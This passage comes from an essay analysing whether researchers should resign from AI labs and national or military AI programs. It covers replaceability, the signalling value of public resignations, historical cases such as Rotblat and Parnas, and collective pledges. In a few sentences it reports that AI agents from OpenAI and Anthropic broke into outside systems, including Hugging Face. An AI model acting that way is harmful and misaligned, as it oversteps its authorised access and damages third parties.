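If a replacement would do the same share of a harmful job's harm and good, the job's net effect is smaller but still negative. Replaceability can make such a job beneficial only if a replacement would do a larger share of the harm than of the good. That was true of MacAskill's trader if a replacement would have kept the money, and Carlsmith believes it is true of himself.

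The harm someone does in a job can also be harder to replace than the good. A brilliant engineer on a team with a routine safety checklist may speed up the program far more than her replacement would, while anyone could complete the checklist. In that case, perhaps she should leave even if the job looks good on balance. People who like their jobs have an obvious reason to believe that someone else would do the harm anyway but not the good, so it helps to ask a colleague on another team to estimate both.

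80,000 Hours' advice to take safety jobs and avoid most others doesn't depend on this asymmetry. The advice is based mainly on whether the work itself reduces risk, and it gives replaceability little weight for either kind of job. That makes it easier to follow, but it may exaggerate both how much a safety researcher achieves and how much harm an ordinary engineer does.

### What carries over to a state program

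The distinction between jobs that reduce risk and jobs that mainly advance capabilities also applies to a state program, though security work may need more thought. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful models from theft is beneficial however responsible the company is. In a national AI program, the most likely thief is a rival state, and good security also helps the program keep its lead. Someone who fears that the rival would use a stolen model recklessly should welcome that security, but someone who thinks the race itself is the main danger has to consider whether a secure lead would make her government more cautious or more willing to press on.

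Advice to choose the most careful employer is harder to follow in a national program. A lab researcher can move to a competitor, as Carlsmith could have done, but a citizen who doubts her country's program can't reasonably join a rival country's. She may be able to switch between contractors, but the most careful company may not be among them, since the Pentagon has been moving its classified work away from Anthropic.

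Carlsmith also arranged to publish freely on AI, needing Anthropic's approval only to write about his work there. He says he would see losing his ability to write as a strong reason to leave. People with access to classified information can't expect such generous terms. A researcher who plans to influence the public debate from inside a state program should find out what she would be allowed to publish before relying on that plan.

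The evidence that 80,000 Hours uses against replaceability also has to be read differently for a national program. Low pay at a government agency doesn't show that talent is plentiful, because the agency may be unable to raise salaries however badly it needs people. A job offer still suggests that someone is better than the next candidate, but only among eligible candidates. If citizenship and clearance rules leave three candidates, the second choice could be much worse than it would be at a lab with thousands of applicants.

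Earning money to give away is a weak reason to stay on a government salary, but it could matter to an employee of a contractor whose shares are valuable. She would have to compare her donations with those her likely replacement would make, and her current pay with what she could earn in a less harmful job.

Effective altruists also recommend some government work. 80,000 Hours lists the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute among the best alternatives to a lab. Both do work on testing AI models, which is different from building more powerful ones for the state. 80,000 Hours also notes that government bodies struggle to compete with the companies on pay. A researcher who left a weapons project for one of them would still be working for a government, but she would take her technical knowledge to an employer that may find it harder to hire someone like her.

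## What does a public resignation achieve?

After the bombing of Hiroshima, a researcher at a large aircraft company asked the mathematician Norbert Wiener for a copy of one of his papers. Wiener refused, because he didn't want to help anyone make weapons, and sent his letter of refusal to the *Atlantic Monthly*. *A brief history of ethically concerned scientists* reproduces the letter, in which Wiener admitted that the man could get the paper anyway if he tried hard enough. But the request gave him a chance to raise the moral issue in public, and he wanted other scientists to think about it before they faced similar requests.

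The aircraft company lost very little, but the letter still reached its readers. A resignation can work the same way. An employer can hire someone else to do the work, but that doesn't undo what colleagues, the public or the legislators who fund the program learned from the resignation. Estimates of lost work leave out this effect, which for some researchers could matter more than the lost work.

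Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) distinguishes leaving an organization (exit) from complaining to it (voice). When someone leaves without saying why, the organization has to guess what was wrong. Complaints tell managers the reason, but they can easily ignore complaints from someone who seems willing to put up with things. A resignation with published reasons combines exit and voice. Hirschman also pointed out that leaving doesn't protect people from an organization whose output affects everybody. Parents who move their children to a private school still live among people who went to public schools. Similarly, a researcher who quits a national AI program will have to live with whatever it builds, so she has a reason to keep criticizing it from outside.

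### How much a departure tells outsiders

Suppose outsiders think there is a 10 percent chance that a national AI program is hiding a serious hazard, such as a model that its own staff can't control. If the hazard exists, there is a 20 percent chance that someone resigns and publicly gives it as the reason. If it doesn't, there is still a 2 percent chance that someone resigns and claims it does, because people sometimes misjudge what they have seen. These figures are invented, but the same method works with others.

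In a hypothetical group of 1,000 programs like this one, 100 hide a hazard, and 20 of those lose someone who gives the hazard as her reason for leaving. Of the 900 safe programs, 18 also lose someone who gives a hazard as the reason. Of the 38 programs with such a resignation, 20 are dangerous, so one resignation raises outsiders' estimate of the chance of a hazard from 10 percent to about 53 percent.

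The result is very different if nobody gives a reason. Suppose that another 15 percent of programs, dangerous and safe alike, lose someone for an ordinary reason such as a better salary. Then 35 of the dangerous programs and 153 of the safe ones have a departure, and outsiders can't tell which departures were about a hazard. Since 35 of these 188 programs are dangerous, an unexplained departure raises the chance of a hazard from 10 percent to about 19 percent.

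Outsiders learn more from a resignation with stated reasons than from an unexplained departure, because the first is ten times as likely in a dangerous program as in a safe one, while the second is only about twice as likely. For example, a legislative committee that orders an inspection whenever it thinks a hazard is at least 30 percent likely would inspect after an explained resignation but not after a silent one. Nearly half of the programs it inspected would be safe, which is a reason for the leaver to describe as exactly as she can what she saw.

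A list of the people who left Google around June 2026 would not have shown which of them left on principle. Alex Turner, a safety researcher, and René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, left that June over the company's work for the Pentagon. Around the same time, Google also lost Noam Shazeer, one of its best-known AI researchers, and Fortune (2026) treated the exit of such stars as a reason to doubt that Google could win the AI race.

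### Why it helps to give something up

In the example, only 2 percent of safe programs lose someone who blames a hazard. The figure would be higher if people could gain by resigning publicly, for instance because they wanted attention or were about to start a rival company. If it were 8 percent, there would be 72 false alarms for every 20 true ones, and a resignation that blamed a hazard would raise the estimated chance of one only to about 22 percent.

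Giving up money or rank makes such motives less likely. Suppose this sacrifice deters most of the people who don't believe their own warning, and false alarms fall to 1 percent. It also deters a few who do believe it, so true alarms fall from 20 percent to 15. A stated resignation now raises the estimated chance of a hazard to about 63 percent. Each warning is more credible, but in five dangerous programs, a critic who would have resigned now stays and says nothing.

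A sacrifice is evidence that the person resigning is sincere, but not that she is right, because someone who has honestly misread a test result will give up just as much. A former employee who still holds shares in an AI company may profit if the public thinks its models are frighteningly powerful, so selling or forfeiting the shares answers the suspicion that she is advertising the models. Rank also adds credibility, because a director has usually seen more of the program than a junior engineer.

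### Two departures from weapons programs

The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the British team at Los Alamos in early 1944 because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. That March he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, say over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. In *Rotblat Account*, he describes the remark as a disagreeable shock. James Chadwick, the head of the British team, told him in October 1944 that intelligence showed the Germans were not working on a bomb, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989. Rotblat then decided to leave.

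Security officers produced a file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the bomb's secrets. He showed that much of it was invented, and the intelligence chief conceded that the file was worthless but still ordered him to tell nobody why he was leaving. Rotblat and Chadwick agreed to say that Rotblat was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. His colleagues gave him a party, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

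The cover story hid Rotblat's real reason for leaving better than silence would have, because it gave his colleagues an ordinary explanation and no cause to look for another. Many of them would have wanted to know the real reason, since they too had joined out of fear of a German bomb. Yet Rotblat doubted that most scientists there would have followed him. Some wanted to see whether the bomb would work, others thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He thought the majority had no moral scruples about the work. The project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan that August.

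Rotblat did not explain his reasons publicly until *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), which he wrote at an editor's urging. By then he had spent 40 years campaigning. He had helped found an association of British atomic scientists and the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met, and he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash in 1995. *A brief history of ethically concerned scientists* credits the conferences with helping to bring about the test ban treaty of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Governments had other reasons to sign those treaties, but whatever Rotblat contributed came from decades of organizing, not from his departure. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the bomb project on moral grounds, but that could inspire others only once they knew about it.

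David Parnas, a computer scientist, made his reasons for resigning public within weeks. In May 1985 the office in charge of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles, asked him to join a panel on the computers that would control it. The work paid $1,000 a day. Parnas had consulted for the military for more than a decade and supported some kinds of weapons research. He resigned on June 28 and enclosed eight short essays on why nobody could trust the software. Parnas set out the argument for other scientists in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, and newspapers printed excerpts. Mohr (1985) reported in *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* Parnas's view that it would never be possible to program the system reliably, or to assume that it would work against a salvo of missiles.

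As Wordyard (2007) notes, Parnas did not object on moral or political grounds. Supporters of missile defense couldn't dismiss him as a pacifist, and other experts could test his reasoning without having to trust him. He told the Los Angeles Times that he was staking his professional reputation on it (*Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*). This made his resignation more useful to outsiders than the one in the numerical example, where they know only that someone has left over a hazard and have to judge how likely she is to be right.

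After resigning, Parnas debated his critics before a Senate subcommittee, according to *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*. But the program's office still received the advice it needed. In early 1986 it released the Eastport Study Group's *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization*, in which experts from industry, government and universities concluded that the computing and software were feasible. Parnas reached a much larger audience by resigning publicly, but he gave up the chance to write a dissent for the office's director as one of its advisers.

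Wordyard adds that the missile-defense work was still going on in 2007. The United States never deployed the shield that Reagan described, but cost, technical difficulties and the end of the Cold War could explain that without Parnas's resignation. Other scientists were also pledging to refuse the program's money, so any effect he had is hard to separate from theirs. In *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), Parnas doubted that media attention was the main way to change policy. He said that scientists who knew the shield was unrealistic had told him it was good for their laboratories.

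He had also expected to lose all his military contracts immediately, but he didn't. This doesn't make him less credible, because a sacrifice shows sincerity if the person expects to make it. Rotblat endured months of surveillance and an accusation of spying, but this didn't add to his credibility at the time because nobody knew why he had left.

A researcher leaving a national AI program can argue from public facts, as Parnas did, if she objects to a goal that the government has announced, such as an autonomous weapon that no one can test under realistic conditions. If her objection depends on what she saw in a classified test, she may have to leave as quietly as Rotblat did.

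### Warnings from inside the AI companies

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 at 75. He said he wanted to speak about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google. He told the New York Times that he consoled himself with the usual excuse, that somebody else would have done his work if he hadn't. He probably gave up little by leaving at that stage of his career. His warning made headlines around the world, and later that month he and the heads of several AI companies signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It is hard to find anything that Google did differently because he left.

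Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024, saying he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly as it approached human-level AI. He refused to sign the non-disparagement agreement OpenAI used for departing staff, although he expected to lose shares he valued at about 85 percent of his family's net worth. The agreements also barred people from acknowledging that the agreements existed, as 80,000 Hours notes, so outsiders who heard no criticism from former employees might have concluded that those employees had none.

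Journalists reported on the terms in May 2024, and the outcry led OpenAI to drop them and promise former staff that it would not cancel their vested shares. This is the clearest case of an AI company changing its conduct after a resignation, though leaked documents and the threat of more bad publicity also played a part. The demand was unusually easy to meet because it was specific, anyone could check whether OpenAI had complied, and it didn't require the company to slow its research. The change may have mattered most for later departures, since former employees could now explain why they had left without risking most of their savings.

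Jan Leike, the head of the Superalignment team, resigned the same month, saying that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He soon took a similar job at Anthropic, so he probably gave up less than Kokotajlo had been willing to. Within two weeks of his announcement, OpenAI set up a board safety committee that included Sam Altman, the chief executive whose priorities Leike had questioned. The committee looks like a response to the criticism, but it is weak evidence that his resignation made the models safer, especially given how often OpenAI reorganized its safety teams afterwards.

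Jacob Coxon attracted far more attention when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. His post announcing the resignation had more than 115 million views within about a day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that a former colleague called him a "normal researcher". Anthropic could presumably find another pretraining researcher, so he may have been fairly replaceable as an employee, but replacing him could not undo the attention his post had drawn.

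Coxon first raised his concerns with his bosses and considered moving to a safety job, but decided that even safety work there would make him complicit in the race. His equity would have started to vest after six months, and he left after four. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Someone with his experience could probably find another well-paid job, so leaving may cost him less in the long run than it seems, but giving up the equity at least removed an obvious motive for exaggerating.

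Coxon's public resignation let outsiders learn what some insiders believed without relying on rumor. He wrote that senior people at the labs softened their language in public and admitted their fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who agreed with him publicly, also admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. Coxon did not expose a secret hazard like the one in the numerical example. He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors but feared what the pressure to win would lead to later, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

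It is less clear whether the resignation changed anyone's behavior. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credited Coxon with bringing three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind the same bill. The article appeared four days after he resigned, and a bill that senators can support that quickly has usually been in preparation for some time. Senators' support also doesn't make a bill law, and the accord the White House announced later in September was voluntary.

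In October Coxon testified before the New York City Council, which was considering a set of AI safety bills. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the council's speaker had asked him to appear. Executives from several AI companies testified under oath the same day. According to News.at's *KI-Experte wiederholt Warnung vor "Auslöschung der Menschheit"* (2026), Coxon told the council that some kind of slowdown might be necessary. The hearing was a real result because executives faced questions they might otherwise have avoided. But a city has little power over what a national government orders from its contractors.

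Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace in an essay published four days after Coxon resigned. Nobody outside the company can tell whether he would have published it that week if Coxon had stayed. OpenAI and Anthropic had both recently disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems, and Anthropic had already said that it was taking steps to put safety before speed when the two conflicted.

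### Departures over military contracts

Resignations over defense work are more relevant to national AI programs, because the researchers object to what a state is buying. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, resigned in March 2026 after the company agreed to provide its models on secure Pentagon systems. She accepted that AI had a role in national security. NPR's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026) reports her complaint that OpenAI had not properly considered the limits on surveillance of Americans and on weapons that kill without human authorization. She gave up a senior post but planned to keep working on robotics.

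OpenAI stood by the agreement. Altman said the company would change the contract to rule out domestic surveillance of Americans, but Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Senior Robotics Exec Resigns Over Pentagon Deal* attributes this to criticism of the deal, not to Kalinowski's departure, though the dates alone might have led someone to credit her.

Turner spent months trying to stop a similar contract at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* recounts how he lobbied Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior AI scientists, and wrote a set of limits for government contracts. He sent the proposal to Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, who passed it to policy staff. Turner says the staff did nothing with it before Google signed a deal in April, even though senior managers had assured him that Google wouldn't sign one. He thinks he may have made the Pentagon more hesitant,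 but says Google accepted even weaker restrictions than OpenAI had.

His essay gives outsiders details that an ordinary resignation letter would leave out, including whom he approached and what they told him. A colleague deciding whether to object from within can learn from it which approaches have already failed. She might also conclude that objecting isn't worth trying, so a detailed account of failed objections could lead more people to leave.

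Dean later left Google too. He had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Turner welcomed his departure as keeping that pledge. But an update to *Why I Left Google DeepMind* concedes that no public information connects the departure to the Pentagon deal. Dean was much better known than Turner and had probably seen more of the company's decisions. Because he stated no reason, outsiders could interpret his departure in almost any way.

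More people left Google DeepMind that October. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher, argued that the company's oversight was too weak for classified military work and that it seemed to have no power to veto what the Pentagon did with its models. Sofia Liguori, an engineer in London, had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through the electrical grid. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she began a combination of sick leave and vacation the day after Google announced the contract. She also objected to Google's work for the Israeli military, and she urged colleagues to "stay human" in her farewell letter.

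Google defended its process for reviewing contracts, and no report of the October resignations describes any change to its agreement with the Pentagon. Dropping the agreement would have meant breaking with a powerful customer, whereas OpenAI had little to lose by abandoning its non-disparagement terms. Other suppliers, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon, had also signed agreements. If a resignation had persuaded Google to withdraw, the Pentagon could have turned to them, as it did when it fell out with Anthropic.

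### What leavers are allowed to say

Kirsch said that Google staff were afraid to speak out because their contracts prohibited public criticism of the company (Paul, 2026, *Google faces exodus after AI workers resign over tech giant's military contracts*). Yet in April, while still employed, he had told a reporter that he was "incredibly ashamed" of the Pentagon deal (International Business Times, *'Incredibly Ashamed'*). Liguori understood that she was barred from criticizing Google for life, but she spoke to the BBC anyway, reasoning that stating facts is not criticism. A court might disagree, and a more cautious person with the same knowledge would have kept quiet.

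A company has to sue to enforce such a contract, whereas someone who reveals classified information can go to prison, even years after leaving the job. Many former officials must also submit what they write for government review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court made a former CIA officer give up his profits from a book he had published without review, although the government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information. Britain's Official Secrets Act of 1989 offers no public interest defense for disclosures. China restricts where people from secret posts can work and travel for a period after they leave.

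An American with a security clearance can lawfully take classified concerns to an inspector general or, under set procedures, to the intelligence committees of Congress without resigning. An inspector general can demand documents that a journalist couldn't get, so a complaint could change what a program does even if the public never hears about it. California's 2025 law on frontier AI also protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities, but it doesn't cover newspaper interviews.

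Secrecy also affects what outsiders can learn when nobody resigns publicly. Of the 1,000 imaginary programs, 962 have no resignation with a stated reason, and 80 of those are dangerous. A year without such a resignation therefore lowers the chance of a hazard from 10 percent to about 8 percent. If the law prevents everyone from stating a reason, the chance stays at 10 percent, so legislators shouldn't be reassured when nobody publicly resigns from a classified laboratory.

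### Repetition and misreading

The National's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026) described Coxon's resignation as the latest in a series of increasingly dire warnings from inside the industry. If people come to expect a warning every few months regardless of what is happening at the labs, they learn less from each one. Suppose they decide that 10 percent of safe programs, rather than 2 percent, lose someone who warns of danger. A resignation that cites danger then raises the chance of a hazard to only 18 percent, no more than an unexplained departure did in the original example. A second person who resigns on the same evidence as the first also adds little information, however sincere she is.

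So far, repetition doesn't seem to have reduced the attention that warnings get. Coxon's warning came more than three years after Hinton's and spread very widely, perhaps because AI agents had attacked a real company two months earlier. People who resign may keep an audience as long as events seem to support them. It is harder to tell whether their warnings still change minds, because view counts include people who scrolled past.

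Even an attentive public can misunderstand why someone left. When the New York Times reported Hinton's departure, he felt he had to explain that he hadn't left to criticize Google, which he thought had acted responsibly. Readers of Coxon's post could easily think he had caught Anthropic hiding something. Headlines can also mislead people about how many have left. Paul's report calls the departures from Google an "exodus" but names only three people who had left, out of well over 100,000 employees.

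A rival government is another audience, and the person resigning cannot control what it concludes. Chinese readers learned of these resignations almost immediately. 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻*, retold the BBC's interview with Liguori within a day, including Google's reply and her remark about never being allowed to criticize the company. IT之家's *Anthropic前研究员将出席纽约AI听证会作证，曾警告AI或毁灭人类* (2026) covered Coxon's testimony before he gave it. Its translation of his best-known sentence kept the word "could" but slightly altered the meaning, so that people who "earnestly" develop AI "firmly" believe it could wipe out humanity.

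Both articles were broadly accurate, but neither shows how Chinese officials interpreted the news. Those officials might take a resignation over safety as evidence that both countries face the same danger and have a reason to negotiate. They might also infer that the American program is further ahead than they had thought, and speed up their own. Or they might conclude that it is losing its best people and that they have a chance to overtake it. Someone who resigns and wants to encourage negotiation can say plainly that the danger isn't limited to her own country's program and that she doesn't want the other side to win the race either.

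## What changes when many people leave together?

David Parnas, the computer scientist who quit a missile-defense panel in 1985, admitted that his refusal would not stop the program. But he wrote that if everyone who knew the shield couldn't be trusted also refused, "there will be no program". *Science and the Military*, a 1988 special issue of the antiwar magazine *Science for the People*, quotes both remarks.

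An employer that knows of three suitable candidates can replace any one of its ten specialists, but not all ten. Colleagues can cover for one missing person for a while, but not if most of the team has gone. The net job effect is an average for single departures, so it doesn't describe what happens when much of a small team leaves at once.

### When one more departure is decisive

Suppose 20 specialists keep a task going. The team can cope with five departures, but the task stops if six people leave, and nobody outside can do the work. One specialist's departure is decisive if exactly five of the other 19 leave. If each of them leaves with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of this is

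11,628 × p⁵ × (1 − p)¹⁴

where 11,628 is the number of ways to choose five people from 19. The result depends heavily on p:

| Chance that each colleague leaves | Task stops if she stays | Task stops if she leaves | Chance that she is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 16% | 33% | 16% |
| 50% | 97% | 99% | 2% |

One team member's departure achieves almost nothing when almost everyone else is content to stay. It also achieves little when half the team is likely to leave, because the task would probably stop even if she stayed. Her departure matters most when the others are likely to bring the team close to the point at which the task would stop.

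If stopping the task would prevent 100 units of harm, her departure prevents about 16 units on average in the middle row and only about 0.2 in the top row. An equal share for each of the 20 specialists would be five units, so "I'm only one of 20" is a poor guide to her influence. She may not know which row she is in, because colleagues who doubt a program often hide their doubts from their managers and therefore from one another.

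Her colleagues are unlikely to decide independently. If her resignation makes them reconsider, and each one's chance of leaving rises from 5 to 10 percent, the chance that the task stops is about 3.5 percent instead of 0.2 percent. If each one's chance of leaving rises to 20 percent, the chance that the task stops is 33 percent. Almost all of her effect then comes from what her colleagues do. Her departure could also make them less likely to leave, for example if the employer raises their pay to keep them.

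### Promising to leave only if others do

A program's 20 specialists might all be willing to resign if at least five others did too, but still stay for years because nobody wants to go first. A conditional pledge can solve this. Each person promises to resign once enough colleagues have made the same promise, so nobody has to leave alone. Someone they trust keeps the list of names secret until then, and if too few people sign, the employer doesn't have to find out who did.

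Some people may sign and then lose their nerve. If the pledge takes effect at six signatures and each signatory has a 90 percent chance of going through with it, all six leave only 53 percent of the time. The other 47 percent of the time, anyone who resigns gives up their job without stopping the task. Requiring eight signatures raises the chance that at least six people leave to 96 percent, but the organizer has to find two more people.

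A group can also promise to leave only if the employer refuses a demand. For example, eight researchers might say they will resign in March unless the agency allows independent tests of its model. This is voice backed by a threat of exit, and if the agency agrees, nobody has to leave. But the warning gives the agency time to look for replacements or persuade a few of the eight to stay. Federal employees may also need legal advice before organizing such a threat, because American law forbids them to strike.

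### Scientists who refused missile-defense money

In the summer of 1985, physicists at the University of Illinois and Cornell began circulating a pledge not to seek or accept money from the Strategic Defense Initiative. In the pledge, which the American Physical Society (APS) reproduces, they argued that respected researchers would lend the program legitimacy by taking part. By May 1986, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. The signers included 57 percent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments.

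The program still had plenty of applicants. Its office said it had received 3,000 unsolicited research proposals in the first months of 1986 and could pay for only 10 percent of them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. Applicants would have had to withdraw about 2,700 of those proposals before the office ran short of research to fund. The best physicists may have been missing, but James Ionson, who ran the university grants, reportedly said that two second-rate scientists were as good as one first-rate one. In constant dollars, the program's spending at universities rose from $24 million in 1985 to $133 million in 1986, then fell to $101 million in 1987.

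The organizers also wanted to persuade Congress, and may have had more success there. Scribner reports in *The SDI 'Quick Fix' Is Fading Fast* that Congress cut the program's 1987 budget request from $4.8 billion to $3.5 billion. A congressional aide told Science for the People that he couldn't say how much of the lost support was due to the boycott, because so many scientific groups had criticized the program. A program spokesman said the boycott had had "absolutely no impact". Even the reduced budget was far larger than the $980 million for missile-defense research in 1983, so at best the pledge helped slow the program's growth.

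Many signatories pledged to refuse grants they had never received. Scientists in government and industrial laboratories had less control over who paid for their work, and for some of them, according to Physics Today, a pledge might have amounted to promising to resign. Instead of pledging, they circulated a letter asking Congress to limit the program, and about 2,100 people signed it. The people closest to the work, who would have been hardest to replace, therefore mostly chose to voice objections rather than leave.

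A telephone poll of 549 randomly chosen physicists also suggests why a complete boycott was unlikely. They considered the program a step in the wrong direction by 54 to 29 percent, but favored basic laboratory research on missile defense by 77 to 21 percent. Many physicists opposed the program but not the kind of research it would have paid them to do.

### Google and Project Maven

Google's staff had more success in 2018. The company was supplying software to Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone surveillance. Nearly 4,000 employees signed an internal petition against the contract, according to Gizmodo (2018), and nearly a dozen resigned. On June 1 the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ended in March 2019.

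Google could easily have filled a dozen vacancies, so the resignations probably mattered more as a sign of how the thousands who had signed might behave and how hard it could become to recruit people like them. The concession was also narrow. The Intercept (2018) reported that Google would continue working on Maven for another nine months and had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts.

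Google said it was only providing open-source software, which the military could use without the company's help, according to Silicon Republic's *Google staff resign in protest of continuing military collaboration*. If that was true, neither Google's participation nor its withdrawal made much difference to the Pentagon.

### The threat to leave OpenAI

In November 2023 OpenAI's staff won a much larger concession without leaving. The board dismissed Sam Altman on a Friday. By Monday about 500 employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned and brought him back, and the number passed 700 that afternoon, according to Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns*. By the end of the day 747 of the 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Altman returned as chief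 executive within the week.

Any one of the 747 signers could have been replaced, but if 97 percent of the staff had left, hardly anyone would have remained to train the replacements. The signers also risked unusually little by threatening to leave. According to the letter, as quoted in SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis*, Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Once most people had signed, not signing may have felt riskier than signing, so the last few hundred signatures are weak evidence of what those people wanted. Investors were also pressing the board at the time.

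People who doubt a national AI program would find it hard to repeat what OpenAI's staff did. The staff wanted to keep doing the same work under the same leader, and if they had moved to Microsoft, they would have taken most of OpenAI's research with them. A group that wants the work to stop has no reason to accept an offer to continue it elsewhere, and a company that wants the work done is unlikely to offer them anything else. The episode also shows that staff acting together can remove a restraint on executives, since OpenAI had set up its board partly to control them.

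### A letter that asked nobody to leave

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several frontier labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement had 1,134 signatories that day and, according to Willison (2026), 1,324 by August 2.

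The signatories made a request but didn't promise to resign or to stop any particular work, so we can't infer from the statement how many would leave. Doubters at each lab did learn from it that others shared their doubts, which someone organizing a conditional pledge would need to know. But 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, were unwilling to be named publicly even though their employers could accept the request, according to a copy of the list posted by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*.

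The employers did accept it. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive signed. OpenAI said that the world might at some point need to pace AI development and that it hoped to help with the tools, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. A company can easily support a slowdown that would also apply to its competitors. The White House accord that the labs signed in September didn't provide a way to slow development. Several companies paused some of their training that summer and autumn, but they had just had serious security incidents, which could explain the pauses without the letter.

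### When another company takes over the work

Even when employees persuade their company to withdraw, the customer can hire another company. Palantir, a data-analysis software company, reportedly took over Google's part of Maven in 2019. The program survived, though it is unclear how much the change delayed the Pentagon. Palantir now operates the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main platform for organizing intelligence, according to MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*.

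Google also returned to military AI work. Days after announcing that it would leave Maven, it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. It removed that promise in February 2025 and signed an AI contract with the Pentagon that July. When employees protested against its agreement on classified work in April 2026, Google kept the agreement. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, wrote that the staff's leverage now appeared limited. The 2018 protest kept Google out of this kind of work for about six years, which was an achievement for its employees, but the Pentagon still got the work done.

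The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the best recent evidence of how long such a switch takes. On February 27, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using the company's models. Substitutes were available, since OpenAI, Google and xAI already had Pentagon contracts, but the department took about eight months, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*.

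It also kept using the models for most of that time. In September Emil Michael, the official in charge, told Vincent that all the work on Maven had moved to other models months earlier. But people familiar with the matter told the BBC that Anthropic's Claude was embedded in Maven, and that the military was still using it for intelligence work and operations against Iran in the week before the department announced it had stopped. Lauren Kahn, a former defense official, said the delay showed that such systems are "not just plug and play".

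Anthropic's refusal was expensive and inconvenient for the Pentagon, but there is no public evidence that it stopped a military operation. Michael claimed that users liked the newer version of ChatGPT better, and said that depending on one model had been a mistake whatever the reason for the dispute. With several suppliers, the next company that refuses will be easier to replace than Anthropic was.

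Anthropic risked its Pentagon contract, and being designated a supply chain risk by Hegseth threatened its business with other military contractors, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Courts have disagreed about whether the designation was legal. In August a judge in California found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it, although she accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers (MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her order). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation two to one, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October and, two weeks later, announced a deal to sell Claude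 to other government agencies at a discount, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. It had lost only one government customer, but another company might still decide that refusing wasn't worth the trouble.

Refusal is harder to organize among companies than among the 20 specialists, because the Pentagon needs only one willing supplier. Suppose four companies could do the work and one refuses. If each of the other three independently has a 30 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all three refuse is less than 3 percent.

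During the dispute, employees of Google and OpenAI signed a joint letter accusing officials of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and said the tactic would work only if nobody knew where the others stood (TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). The letter showed where some staff stood, but it didn't commit either company, and both signed agreements with the Pentagon within about two months. A formal pact among the companies could have bound them, but competitors who agree not to sell to a customer may be breaking antitrust law.

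### When a rival state continues

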